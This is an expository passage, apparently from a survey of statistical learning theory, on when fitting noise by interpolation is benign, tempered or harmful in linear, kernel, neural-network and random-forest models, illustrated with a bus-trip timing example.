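Effective ranks depend on the weak directions, which contribute little to the usual measures of distance between covariance matrices. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 irrelevant features have variance 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Each variance changes by at most 1% of the largest variance. Yet R₁ falls from 10,000 to about 390, and the prediction error added by fitting noise rises from 0.02σ² to 0.19σ² under the formula that Imanov and colleagues use. The model now fits a large share of the noise with the 100 stronger features, which vary enough for that noise to affect new predictions.

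Imanov and colleagues prove that this fragility persists in large samples. As n grows, the relative size of the change can shrink to zero while the risk added by noise still rises from zero to about 0.17σ², which turns benign overfitting into tempered overfitting. Altering k directions by any amount changes D/n by at most 3k/n, so even large changes have little effect when k is small compared with n. The directions that matter most have variances near κ, the boundary between the directions the model fits and those it mostly doesn't. Their theorems concern the approximate formula for the risk, which agreed with their simulations. An estimated covariance matrix can therefore look accurate by the usual measures and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether interpolation is safe.

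### Spikes in kernel models

A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. A kernel model predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ). Its minimum-norm interpolator has weights α = K⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between training inputs. K has the same role as XXᵀ in linear regression.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, designed a kernel whose interpolator is a smooth function plus narrow spikes. They add to an ordinary smooth kernel a second kernel, multiplied by a small number ρ, that is 1 when two inputs coincide and drops to almost zero a very short distance away. Different training inputs are too far apart for the second kernel to register, so K is approximately S + ρI, where S is the matrix for the smooth kernel. The weights are then

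α = (S + ρI)⁻¹y,

which are exactly the weights of kernel ridge regression with penalty ρ. At almost every new input the spikes are negligible, and the interpolator makes the ridge prediction. At training input xᵢ the spike adds ραᵢ, which is the ridge model's training residual. If the ridge model predicts 41 minutes for an 8:00 bus trip that took 52, the interpolator has a spike 11 minutes high at that departure time. The 10,000 weak features had the same effect in linear regression, because they too added nearly a multiple of the identity to the matrix.

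Haas and colleagues prove that this interpolator's excess risk goes to zero, even with few input variables, if ρ shrinks slowly and the spikes narrow quickly. With d input variables, the typical distance between neighbouring cases shrinks as n^(−1/d), while the spike width shrinks faster than n^(−2/d). With suitable choices, the interpolator's excess risk falls about as fast as that of the best regularised method. The smooth kernel and ρ therefore determine the accuracy, and interpolation by itself neither helps nor harms it.

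Local averaging can produce spikes without a matrix inverse. The Nadaraya–Watson method predicts a weighted average of the training outcomes, with weights that depend on each training input's distance from the new input. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov studied weights of the form (distance/h)^(−a) within a window of radius h, and zero outside it. The weight grows without bound as the distance goes to zero, so the prediction passes through every training point. They showed that the method learns at the best possible rate for functions of a given smoothness when the exponent a is below d/2, where d is the input dimension, and h is chosen suitably.

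These spikes can be very narrow in the bus data. With a window of 10 minutes either side, a = 0.4 and about 30 trips spread evenly across the window, a trip one minute away has a weight of 2.5, compared with an average of about 1.7, so the prediction is still an average over many trips. One trip would outweigh all the others together only if its departure time were within about 0.03 seconds of the new one. Interpolation comes from the infinite weight at zero distance, and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin point out that h controls the smoothing.

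### One exponent, three outcomes

Without the window, the exponent alone decides how far the average reaches. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, studied this for two classes, labelled −1 and 1, with each training label flipped with probability q. The method adds up all the labels, each divided by its distance to the new input raised to the power β, and predicts the sign of the total. It interpolates for every β > 0. Their results depend on how β compares with the number of input variables d:

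- If β = d, overfitting is benign, as Devroye and colleagues had proved in 1998.
- If β > d, overfitting is tempered. Leaving aside the flips in new labels, the error rate stays above zero but is at most about proportional to q, up to logarithmic factors.
- If β < d, overfitting can be catastrophic. For some true patterns the error rate stays above a constant, however rare the flips are.

This use of "catastrophic" is broader than Mallinar and colleagues' definition, which requires the classifier to do no better than guessing.

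The reason is that in d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest training case is roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so the case's weight is proportional to i^(−β/d). The table shows the result for a million training cases, assuming all distances take these typical values.

| Exponent β | Share of weight on the nearest case | Share on the nearest 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2d | 61% | over 99.9% |
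| d | 7% | 68% |
| d/2 | 0.05% | 10% |

When β = 2d, a few neighbours determine the prediction, and flipped labels among them cause errors no matter how much data there is. When β = d/2, distant cases together outweigh nearby ones, and the classifier can miss the pattern even without noise. When β = d, the weight spreads over more and more neighbours but stays concentrated near the new input. This spreading is slow, since the nearest case's share of the weight falls only as 1/log n.

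Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov could use exponents far below d because their window excludes distant cases. Barzilai and colleagues' theorems cover classification with randomly flipped labels, but the shares in the table also apply to an average of numerical outcomes.

### Why few input variables make it harder

Standard kernels do not make spikes narrow enough when the number of input variables is small and fixed. With one input, the minimum-norm interpolator for the Laplace kernel looks like a rope hanging from nails at the data points. A wide kernel gives nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, and a very narrow one gives spikes with a prediction of zero between them. Neither converges to f. Rakhlin and Zhai proved that, for any fixed odd number of inputs, no width makes the interpolator converge to f, even if the width is chosen using the data.

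Haas and colleagues extended such results to models that only partly fit the noise. Their theorem covers functions whose training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and whose norm, which measures the size of their derivatives, is comparable to that of the minimum-norm interpolator. The excess risk of these functions stays above a constant multiple of σ². Stopping training shortly before a perfect fit therefore does not solve the problem.

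Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove a similar result for a wider class of norms. A Sobolev norm combines the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order k, each measured by an average of p-th powers, where p is not the number of features. They consider any interpolator whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, for k between d/p and 1.5d/p. With high probability in large samples, its excess risk is at least a positive constant times γ^(−pd/(kp−d)). One corollary shows that overfitting remains harmful when the noise is normal and its variance changes continuously with the input.

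The proof adds up the errors around individual training points. A fixed share of the points have noticeable noise and no very close neighbour. A smooth function that passes through such a point needs some distance to return to f, so it is wrong throughout a region with a volume of order 1/n. The number of these regions is proportional to n, so the total error does not shrink as n grows.

The guarantee weakens quickly for rougher functions. With five inputs, k = 3 and p = 2, the lower bound is proportional to γ^(−10), so doubling the allowed norm divides it by about 1,000. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the deliberately spiky interpolators of Haas and colleagues, whose derivatives are far larger than those of a standard minimum-norm interpolator.

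More input variables can help standard kernels too. The survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin gives a bound for a family of kernels with d independent inputs. When n is between d and d², the noise adds at most a constant times σ²(d/n + n/d²) to the prediction error. Linear functions of the inputs act as the strong directions, and products of inputs act as the weak ones. With d = 100 and n = 1,000 the expression is 0.2σ², but at n = 10,000 it is about σ², because the weak directions no longer greatly outnumber the cases.

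### Small changes to the input

A low average error does not rule out large errors close to the inputs that new cases actually have. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the worst squared error when an adversary may move each input by a distance of up to δ. For a linear model, this worst-case error is at least

δ²‖θ̂‖² + the ordinary excess risk,

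averaged over training data, and at most twice that. They prove that when the minimum-norm interpolator overfits benignly and the noise is not too small, its ordinary excess risk goes to zero while its worst-case error grows without limit.

The example with 10,000 irrelevant features shows how this happens. The squared coefficients on those features add up to about 99σ². Moving an input by 0.1 in the direction of these coefficients, a small distance compared with a typical input length of 1.4, changes the prediction by 0.1 × √99 × σ, or about σ. The true function would change by at most 0.1|θ|. A random move of the same length would change the prediction by only about 0.01σ, because it would almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to the coefficients. Test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data therefore rarely reveal this sensitivity.

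Fitted noise causes this lack of robustness, since Hao and Zhang note that an interpolator of noise-free data remains robust. A ridge penalty does not necessarily help, because they show that, under a further condition on the signal, no single penalty makes both the ordinary and the worst-case error small.

### What accurate means reveal about unequal noise

The calculations so far mostly use one noise variance for all cases. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, allow the errors to be correlated and to have different variances. They put the variances on the diagonal of an n × n matrix Ω and the covariances elsewhere. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the expected error due to noise is

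(tr Ω / n) × E[tr((XᵀX)†Σ)].

The trace, tr Ω, is the sum of the diagonal entries, so tr Ω/n is the average noise variance. The other factor depends only on the features (Σ is their covariance matrix and † marks a generalised inverse). Correlations between errors therefore don't affect the expected error. If half the cases have variance 1 and half have variance 3, the expected error is the same as if all had variance 2.

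Lee and Lee tried this on wage data from the 2018 American Community Survey. They predicted average log wages for groups of Californian men with the same age, type of degree and field of study, using 1,415 training groups and up to 2,182 regressors. They then added artificial noise, keeping its variance fixed while varying how much of it was common to everyone in a field. The test errors hardly changed, especially when there were more regressors than groups.

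The theorem applies when there are more regressors than cases, the errors are independent of the features, and the result is averaged over possible training inputs. The distribution of X must also stay the same when any rotation mixes the training cases, as it does for independent, normally distributed inputs with mean zero. No case then receives systematically more weight than another. The condition on the errors matters most here. It allows variances to differ between cases or groups, but it excludes a conditional variance σ²(x) that changes with the features.

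In the example with 10,000 irrelevant features, let the useful feature z be normally distributed, and compare three noise patterns, each with an average variance of 2. Constant noise adds about 0.04 to the prediction error, as does noise with variance 1 for negative z and 3 for positive z. But noise with variance 1 + z² adds about 0.06, because the noisiest cases also have the most influence on the useful coefficient. So the average variance is not always enough to determine the added error, though the mean predictions remain accurate even with the third pattern.

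Good predictions of the mean are therefore little help in finding where the noise is large. The interpolator has the same expected accuracy and zero residuals whether the noise variance is constant or depends on the sign of z. Suppose someone learns the average variance of 2 from new data and uses it to give every prediction a 95% interval. If the noise is normal and its variance depends on the sign of z, those intervals contain about 99% of outcomes for negative z but only 89% for positive z.

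## Neural networks: how much harm fitting noise does to predictions

Linear and kernel models can fit noise and keep the conditional mean almost intact, but only under demanding conditions that trained networks seldom meet. In most experiments, overfitting in ordinary interpolating networks is tempered. Existing proofs of benign overfitting in trained networks assume either a large or growing input dimension or an unusual starting point for training.

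### Very wide networks as kernel models

Training moves a network's weights from random starting values W₀ to new values W. If the movement is small, the prediction is approximately

f_W(x) ≈ f_W₀(x) + ∇f_W₀(x) · (W − W₀),

where ∇f_W₀(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. These derivatives depend only on x and the starting weights, so they act as fixed features, and the network becomes a linear regression with one feature per weight. The matching kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f_W₀(x) · ∇f_W₀(x′), is the neural tangent kernel. The approximation improves with width, because each weight in a wide network has to move less.

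Mallinar and colleagues used this connection to predict how much harm noise does. If a kernel's eigenvalues fall in proportion to i^(−α), with α > 1, the test error of its interpolator tends to ασ², so fitting the noise adds (α − 1)σ². For a network that uses the ReLU function, max(0, z), as most modern networks do, and whose inputs spread over a d-dimensional surface, α = (d + 1)/d and the added error is about σ²/d. With ten dimensions, that is a tenth of the noise variance, however large the training set. This formula is only a rough guide. For one-dimensional inputs it gives an added error of σ², but the Laplace kernel, which has the same α, approaches straight-line interpolation between neighbouring points, which adds only 0.67σ².

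The kernel approximation leaves out feature learning, which is much of what people expect a network to do. Its hidden units barely move from their random starting values, so they cannot adapt to the parts of the input that matter.

### A race between signal and noise

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses networks whose hidden units change during training. Each case consists of two patches of d numbers, like two parts of an image. One patch is yμ, where y is the label (−1 or 1) and μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is a random vector ξ, independent of the label, with standard deviation σ_p in each entry. The network applies m filters per class to both patches, raises the positive part of each response to a power q > 2, and subtracts one class's average from the other's. Gradient descent changes only the filters.

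Each training step adds multiples of the training patches to a filter w, so at any time

w = w₀ ± γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖².

The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρᵢ measures how much it has memorised the irrelevant patch of case i. Large values of either coefficient fit the training labels equally well, but only a large γ helps with new cases, which have different irrelevant patches.

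The proof divides training into two stages. Early on, the outputs are close to zero and every case pulls on the filters with about the same force. A filter's response u to a patch then grows at a rate proportional to A·u^(q−1). For the signal, A is ‖μ‖², because every case contains it. For the irrelevant patch of case i, A is only ‖ξᵢ‖²/n, because a single case contains it. Starting from u₀, the response needs a time roughly proportional to 1/(A·u₀^(q−2)) to become large, and u₀ is proportional to the length of the patch. The times are therefore proportional to

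1/‖μ‖^q for the signal and n/‖ξ‖^q for an irrelevant patch.

The signal wins the race if n‖μ‖^q exceeds ‖ξ‖^q. Since ‖ξ‖ is about σ_p√d, the condition for a harmless fit is, up to logarithmic factors,

n · SNR^q > 1, where SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d).

In the second stage, each training example has less influence on the network as the network fits it, but whichever of the signal or the noise was learned faster in the first stage stays ahead. If that was the signal, the training loss falls to any chosen level ε and the test loss to at most 6ε + exp(−n²). If the inequality is reversed, the training loss falls just as far, but the test loss stays at a constant level.

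With q = 3 and 1,000 cases, the signal can be as little as a tenth as long as the irrelevant patch. But for q = 3 the theorem also requires d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which is more than 10¹² numbers per patch, compared with 3,072 in a whole CIFAR-10 photograph.

All the labels in this model are correct, and in the harmless case the network does not memorise the irrelevant patches. The theorem therefore explains how a network that could memorise its data learns the right feature instead, but it does not show that the network would still predict well if some labels were wrong.

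Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, filled that gap by flipping each label with a small probability p and using the ordinary ReLU. The signal in a mislabelled case points to the wrong class, so the network can fit that case only by memorising its irrelevant patch. If n‖μ‖⁴ is above a constant multiple of σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most

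p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C σ_p⁴d)),

where C is a constant and p is the lowest error possible. If n‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller multiple of σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

A rough calculation gives this threshold. With the ordinary ReLU, a strong response no longer speeds up its own growth, so the network learns the signal and memorises the patches at the same time. When the memorised coefficients reach about 1, the signal coefficient is about n‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d). On a new case, the n memorised patches together contribute a random amount of about √(n/d), because the new patch is nearly perpendicular to each of them. The signal is larger than this when n‖μ‖⁴ > σ_p⁴d. For 100 cases, d = 100,000 and σ_p = 1, a signal of length 5.6 is enough, up to constants, although the irrelevant patches are about 316 long. In the linear example, the 10,000 irrelevant features limited the effect of the fitted noise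 on predictions in the same way.

Both proofs require many more dimensions (d) than cases (n). Even the version by Kou and colleagues requires d to be at least of order n². Their error bounds also depend only on the sign of the output, so a classifier can predict the right class almost every time and still give badly wrong probabilities.

### Label noise in image classifiers

Mallinar and colleagues tested how ordinary networks behave as the training set grows while the input dimension stays fixed. They replaced up to 50% of the training labels with wrong ones for two classes, and up to 90% for ten, then measured the error on correctly labelled test images. They trained without weight decay, dropout or other regularisation so that the networks would fit the wrong labels.

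| Task | Network | Trained to interpolation | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | Wide ResNet | Tempered | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Wide ResNet | Tempered | Not tested |
| House-number photographs, digit 0 or 1 | Wide ResNet | Tempered | Close to benign |
| Handwritten digits, even or odd | Three-layer ReLU network | Tempered | Benign |
| CINIC-10, ten classes | VGG-19 | Tempered | Not tested |

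For the interpolating networks, plots of test error against the share of wrong training labels approached straight lines with a slope of about one. With 20% of the training labels wrong, such a network misclassifies roughly 20% of correctly labelled test images. In large samples, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier is equally sensitive to noise. If new labels are wrong equally often and independently, a two-class network's predictions differ from 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them, compared with 20% for the best classifier.

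These results come from moderately sized image datasets, and the VGG-19 result comes from a single run. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks are benign on other tasks. Their kernel theory suggests that regression is usually less sensitive to fitting noise than classification, and that the error this adds to regression is well below the noise variance when the inputs have several dimensions.

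### Early stopping

Networks tend to learn the conditional mean before they fit the noise, so stopping training early enough can limit the harm to their predictions. Mallinar and colleagues showed this in a regression experiment with inputs on a sphere in five dimensions, a conditional mean of 1 everywhere, and noise with variance 1. They trained a ReLU network with four layers of about 500 units. At every sample size, training and test error fell together until the test error was close to its minimum of 1. Once the training error dropped below 1, the network had started to fit noise. The test error then rose before levelling off at a finite value above 1, as in tempered overfitting.

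For very wide networks, a bound shows why noise takes longer to fit. It comes from Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*. They consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for a fixed kernel whose largest value k(x, x) is κ. After training for time t from a prediction of zero,

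expected training error ≥ σ² − 2σ√(κt/n).

With σ² = κ = 1 and t = n/100, the training error is still at least 0.8 on average. The time needed to fit a fixed fraction of the noise therefore grows at least in proportion to n. The time needed to learn a given conditional mean depends mainly on that function and the kernel. So with a larger sample, there is a longer period in which the network has learned the mean but little of the noise.

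In practice σ² is unknown, so the stopping point has to be chosen using held-out data. For the house-number networks, Mallinar and colleagues chose it by two-fold cross-validation, separately for each noise level and sample size. As with kernel models, stopping just short of a perfect fit may be too late. But if training stops near the minimum test error, most of the noise is still in the training residuals, so early stopping protects the estimates of both the variance and the mean.

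### From tempered to benign as inputs are added

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, studied the role of input dimension in a simple task where the correct label is always 1, but each training label is −1 with probability p. They used two-layer ReLU networks and the logistic loss. Once such a network classifies every training case as labelled, further training by gradient flow moves it towards a solution of a constrained problem, which is to minimise the sum of squared weights while classifying every training case as labelled by at least a fixed margin. This solution may not be the best one overall, so the theorems differ in how good a solution they assume.

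With one input, overfitting is tempered. If the solution is a local minimum of the constrained problem, the error on correct labels is proportional to p. When a case mislabelled −1 lies between two cases labelled 1, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at the mislabelled case to 1 at each neighbour, so the prediction is wrong over half of each gap. More data shortens the gaps but adds mislabelled cases in the same proportion, so the total error stays the same.

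Overfitting becomes benign when the input dimension d is large. The theorem holds when d is at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, the noise rate is below some constant, and the weights are not much larger than the smallest possible. The network can fit the data with small weights by using its bias terms, the constants added inside each unit, to give every input a positive output, and then correcting only the mislabelled examples. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all of those examples, so the corrections hardly affect its output. This argument depends on the bias terms. Without them, a network with two hidden units is wrong on at least half of all inputs as soon as the training data contain one label of −1.

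Kornowski and colleagues also trained networks of 1,000 hidden units on 500 and 2,000 cases, with noise rates from 5% to 50%. As they increased the dimension relative to the number of cases, the error gradually fell from being proportional to the noise rate to nearly zero, although noise rates close to 50% still caused substantial errors at the highest dimensions. Networks with 50 and 3,000 units had almost the same errors, and adding a third layer made no visible difference. Overfitting became benign at dimensions well below what the theorem requires, which for 500 cases is about 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

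For a fixed list of inputs, collecting more data can move a network from nearly benign to tempered overfitting. In the experiment that prompted this work, Mallinar and colleagues trained a network on the same task with ten inputs and up to 360,000 cases, and it still did not output 1 everywhere. The number of pixels or columns can also overstate the dimension if the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions. The high-dimensional theorem assumes that the correct label never changes, which is the easiest possible target, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

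### Regression with trained networks

Squared error penalises large mistakes heavily, so regression can go wrong in a way that classification error would hide. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues proved in 2023 that when two-layer ReLU networks with one input fit noisy data using the smallest possible weights, the overfitting is tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error. Both can be true only if the network makes enormous errors on a very small share of inputs, so the median prediction may still look fine.

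*Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2024) proves that, after suitable training by gradient flow, such a network has both training error and excess risk below any chosen ε with high probability. The result assumes inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, bounded outcomes, and enough cases and hidden units. The conditional mean can be any bounded function. The input dimension has to grow, but only logarithmically. The proof compares the network with a hypothetical copy trained on the whole population, and it works in the kernel regime, where the hidden units change little during training.

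Their 2025 paper, revised in November 2026, keeps the dimension fixed. This is harder, because ordinary ReLU kernels are tempered there. Park and colleagues overcome the problem by changing the starting weights. A tiny fraction of the hidden units start with normally distributed weights and respond to large parts of the sphere. All the others start out active only on a very small cap around a random point. The tangent kernel is then a mixture of a broad kernel and a narrow one. If the training inputs are far enough apart, its matrix is proportional to

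G + rI,

where G is the matrix of the broad kernel and r is a number set by the mixture. This is the spiky kernel construction of Haas and colleagues, now as a finite network with an ordinary activation function. The broad units learn the ridge estimate, and the narrow units add the spikes. At a new input, the typical size of the spikes is at most √(n·a^(d−1)), where a is twice the radius of a cap.

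The training error and excess risk both go to zero as n grows, and so does the excess risk of the exact interpolator that training finally reaches. These results hold even if the conditional variance changes with x.

The conditions are very far from practice. For 1,000 cases on an ordinary sphere of radius 1 (d = 3), the schedule that Park and colleagues use gives the caps a radius of about 0.00005, while neighbouring cases are typically about 0.06 apart. In their explicit rate, the sufficient width grows as n¹⁰ when d = 3, which here means 10³⁰ hidden units before constants and logarithms, and the training time grows roughly as n³. A smaller network might be enough, since the bound is only sufficient. In their numerical illustration with 250 to 4,000 cases, the excess risk fell from 0.143σ² to 0.0055σ², but they calculated it from the kernel equations, not a trained network. It remains open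 whether the result extends to inputs that are not uniform on a sphere, and whether training could produce narrow units from a start that does not depend on n.

Architecture may also limit the harm, whatever the training method. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network drawn at random from all weight settings that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. They assume that a much smaller network could compute the true function and that someone has altered a share s of the training outcomes. For suitably chosen depths and sample sizes, the share of new inputs with predictions outside the tolerance is then at most about W·s, where W is the network's width and logarithmic factors are omitted. This bound is informative when only a few outcomes are wrong. Ordinary regression noise alters every outcome, so s equals 1 and the bound exceeds 1, which puts no limit on the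 share of inaccurate predictions.

### What to expect from an ordinary network

It is reasonable to expect tempered overfitting from a network with standard starting weights that is trained to interpolation on many more cases than input dimensions. In classification, the extra error can be about as large as the share of wrong labels. In regression, the wide-network theory suggests an added error of about σ²/d, and in the five-dimensional experiment the error was also finite but did not vanish. With only one or two inputs, such as the departure time of a bus, interpolation is a poor choice.

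A simple way to check a particular network is to train it on two separate halves of the data and compare the predictions at new inputs, whose outcomes needn't be known. In regression, half the mean squared difference estimates the variance of the fitted model, which is the part of the excess risk that fitted noise increases. If the two sets of bus predictions differ by 4 minutes (root mean square), that variance is 8 squared minutes. The comparison doesn't detect bias that both halves share. Nikolaou's related measure for classifiers uses how much the predicted class varies between training samples. On 15 real datasets with label noise, choosing among large models by this measure gave 60% less regret (the shortfall from the best candidate) than choosing by error on a held-out set. The measure can fail when the candidates underfit or when some classes have more label errors than others.

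Fitting noise often harms the predicted mean much less than the variance estimate. If a wide ReLU network with ten input dimensions has an excess risk of 0.1σ², the standard deviation of its prediction errors is only about 5% larger than a perfect model's, because √1.1 is about 1.05. But its training residuals are all zero, so a variance estimate computed directly from them is also zero.

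## Random forests and boosting: how averaging removes fitted noise

A random forest averages deep trees that each fit noise, and the average usually predicts much better than any one tree. The forest's training error is a poor guide to how well it predicts. In *To Bag is to Prune*, Goulet Coulombe (2020) compared several methods on the Abalone data, which relate the age of 4,177 sea snails to their physical measurements. The table gives R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, for the training cases (70% of the data) and for the rest.

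| Method | Training R² | Test R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, default settings | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| MARS (a sum of bent lines) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Boosted trees | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Single pruned tree | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The other methods explain nearly as much variation in new data as in training, because Goulet Coulombe chose their settings by cross-validation. The forest explains 92% of the variation in training and 56% in new data. Only MARS predicts new cases better than the forest, and only slightly, although a gap as large as the forest's would normally suggest harmful overfitting.

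### Early splits survive later overfitting

Goulet Coulombe's explanation starts with the order of a tree's splits. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best split for the cases at hand and never revises it. In the bus data, the tree uses all the trips to place the first split at 9:30. Later splits may isolate single trips and fit their noise, but they cannot move the first one.

Least squares lacks this protection because it estimates all coefficients together. Every irrelevant regressor makes the useful coefficients noisier, and averaging many such models still relies on those noisy coefficients. Goulet Coulombe simulated this with 100 cases, 10 useful regressors and a growing number of useless ones. Once there were enough regressors to interpolate the data, averaged least-squares models had errors orders of magnitude larger than those of averaged models built by a greedy method,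 which adds one regressor at a time without changing the earlier coefficients.

Suppose that a tree's useful splits come first and leave a group of N cases with the same conditional mean μ, so that y_i = μ + ε_i within the group. The best prediction for a new case in the group is then the group's average outcome. A fully grown tree instead keeps splitting until each case has its own leaf, so tree b returns the outcome of a single case, y_{i(b)}. A forest of B trees predicts

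f̂(x) = (1/B) Σ_b y_{i(b)}.

In what Goulet Coulombe calls a perfectly random forest, each tree is equally likely to return any of the N outcomes for a new case. If there are B = rN trees and r is large, each outcome appears about r times in the sum, so

f̂(x) ≈ (1/B) Σ_i r y_i = (1/N) Σ_i y_i.

A random forest approximates the average that a single tree would predict if it stopped splitting at the right point. Suppose that average covers a group of 30 bus trips with a noise variance of 64 squared minutes. A single fully grown tree adds 64 to the expected squared error, while the average of all 30 trips adds only 64/30, or about 2.1. Approximating that average with 500 random draws from the group adds another 0.1.

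Real trees are not perfectly random, so Goulet Coulombe used simulations to test how close they come. The simulations used five kinds of conditional mean, 400 training cases and a signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of f(x) divided by the noise variance) of 4 or 1. In a benchmark ensemble, each tree received its own new sample. As a single tree grew deeper, it typically became more accurate, then less accurate as it began to fit noise. The benchmark never became less accurate as its trees grew deeper, and neither did an ordinary ensemble whose trees all came from one sample of 400.

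The ordinary ensemble also did much better than the best pruned single tree, so pruning alone cannot explain its advantage. Goulet Coulombe suggests that a single tree does worse because each split treats the earlier ones as fixed, although they are only estimates, and small errors accumulate down the tree. Averaging over bootstrap samples allows for other plausible sequences of splits. On this view, a forest approximates a pruned version of some ideal tree, but Goulet Coulombe presents this as a conjecture that the simulations cannot test.

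### What bootstrap sampling leaves in the residuals

Averaging does not remove a training case's noise from the prediction at its own input. A bootstrap sample of n draws misses a given case with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.368, so about 63.2% of the trees contain it. If each leaf holds one case, all these trees return the recorded outcome y_i. The others were grown without the case, and their average is its out-of-bag prediction, f̂_oob(x_i). The forest's prediction is therefore

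f̂(x_i) ≈ 0.632 y_i + 0.368 f̂_oob(x_i),

and subtracting it from y_i gives

y_i − f̂(x_i) ≈ 0.368 (y_i − f̂_oob(x_i)).

A training residual is thus about 0.368 times the out-of-bag residual, and its square about 0.135 times. These figures are approximate because, in a forest of 500 trees, the share of trees trained on a given case varies by about two percentage points from case to case. Leaves also often hold more than one case, which makes the training residuals larger. Zhou and Mentch (2021) point out in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* that R's randomForest package uses a default minimum node size of 5 for regression.

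Goulet Coulombe's results allow a rough check. For Abalone, the unexplained share of variance is 0.08 in training and 0.44 in testing, a ratio of 0.18. Across all 14 datasets that are not time series, the ratio lies between about 0.14 and 0.22, slightly above 0.135, as expected if some leaves hold several cases. In the forest-fire data, the forest had a training R² of 0.81 but a test R² of −0.11, so it predicted the test data worse than a constant.

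Estimating the noise from the training residuals would give a standard deviation of about 3 minutes for the 8:00 bus, but the true value is 8 minutes. With normal errors, nominal 95% intervals built from these residuals would contain only about 53% of new outcomes.

The noise is still recoverable, however, unlike in an exact interpolator. The factor of 0.368 is about the same for every case, so the residuals at 8:00 remain larger than those at 22:00, and out-of-bag residuals are not shrunk. Both sources of information disappear if every tree receives the full dataset, because the training residuals are then zero and no case is out of bag for any tree. If each tree receives a random share a of the cases, drawn without repeats, the factor is 1 − a, so smaller subsamples leave more of the noise in the residuals.

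### Averaging needs trees that disagree

A forest removes more noise from new predictions when its trees return different cases more often. Let w_j(x) be the share of full-depth trees that return the outcome of case j at a new input x. If the final leaves do not depend on the outcomes, noise adds σ² Σ_j w_j(x)² to the expected squared error, as it does for any linear smoother. In a large forest, the sum Σ_j w_j(x)² is the probability that two trees picked at random return the same case. It is 1/N in the perfectly random forest and 1 if all the trees are identical.

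A real forest can be far from perfectly random, as the bus data show. Departure time is the only input, so the algorithm has no choice of variables to randomise. If it places cuts midway between neighbouring cases, as is usual, each full-depth tree returns the outcome of the nearest trip in its own sample. Under the bootstrap, the nearest trip in the full dataset has a weight of 0.632, the next nearest 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.233, and so on. The table gives the resulting noise error for a large dataset and many trees.

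| Trips each tree receives | Weight on the nearest trip | Error added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | σ² |
| A bootstrap sample | 0.632 | 0.46σ² |
| A random half | 0.5 | 0.33σ² |
| A random tenth | 0.1 | 0.05σ² |

More data does not change these figures, so overfitting is tempered in this one-input forest with ordinary bootstrap samples. It can become benign if the share of trips used for each tree shrinks towards zero while the number of trips per tree still grows. *Consistency of random forests* (2014), an early theoretical treatment of this requirement, explains that a forest cannot converge to f if a single training case influences its prediction too much. *On the asymptotics of random forests* (2014) proves that with suitable subsampling, trees with one case per leaf can form a forest that converges, although each tree alone does not. The proof does not settle whether forests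 with bootstrap samples converge, because each training case then appears in a fixed share of the trees.

Tang, Garreau and von Luxburg (2018), in *When do random forests fail?*, turn the idea into a necessary condition for forests whose splits ignore the outcomes. The excess risk can go to zero only if the expected sum of squared weights does. Without subsampling, some highly random trees still violate this condition because they tend to keep a new case together with its nearest neighbour. But if subsampling gives every tree the same small number of cases however large the dataset, the leaves stay wide and the forest misses local detail.

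With several inputs, choosing variables at random can make trees differ even when they are all trained on the same data. Arnould and colleagues used such forests to work out when a forest can interpolate its training data exactly and still have an excess risk that goes to zero.

| Type of forest | Exact interpolation | Excess risk goes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Centred: cuts each box in half along a random variable | Only by chance, in very deep trees | No, at interpolating depths |
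| Kernel: centred trees, but pools all cases that share a leaf with x | Only one case per leaf on average | Yes, proved for more than five inputs |
| Median: cuts at the median of a random variable, no bootstrap | Yes | Yes, proved |
| Standard, no bootstrap | Yes | Yes, in simulations |
| Standard, with bootstrap | No | Yes, in simulations |

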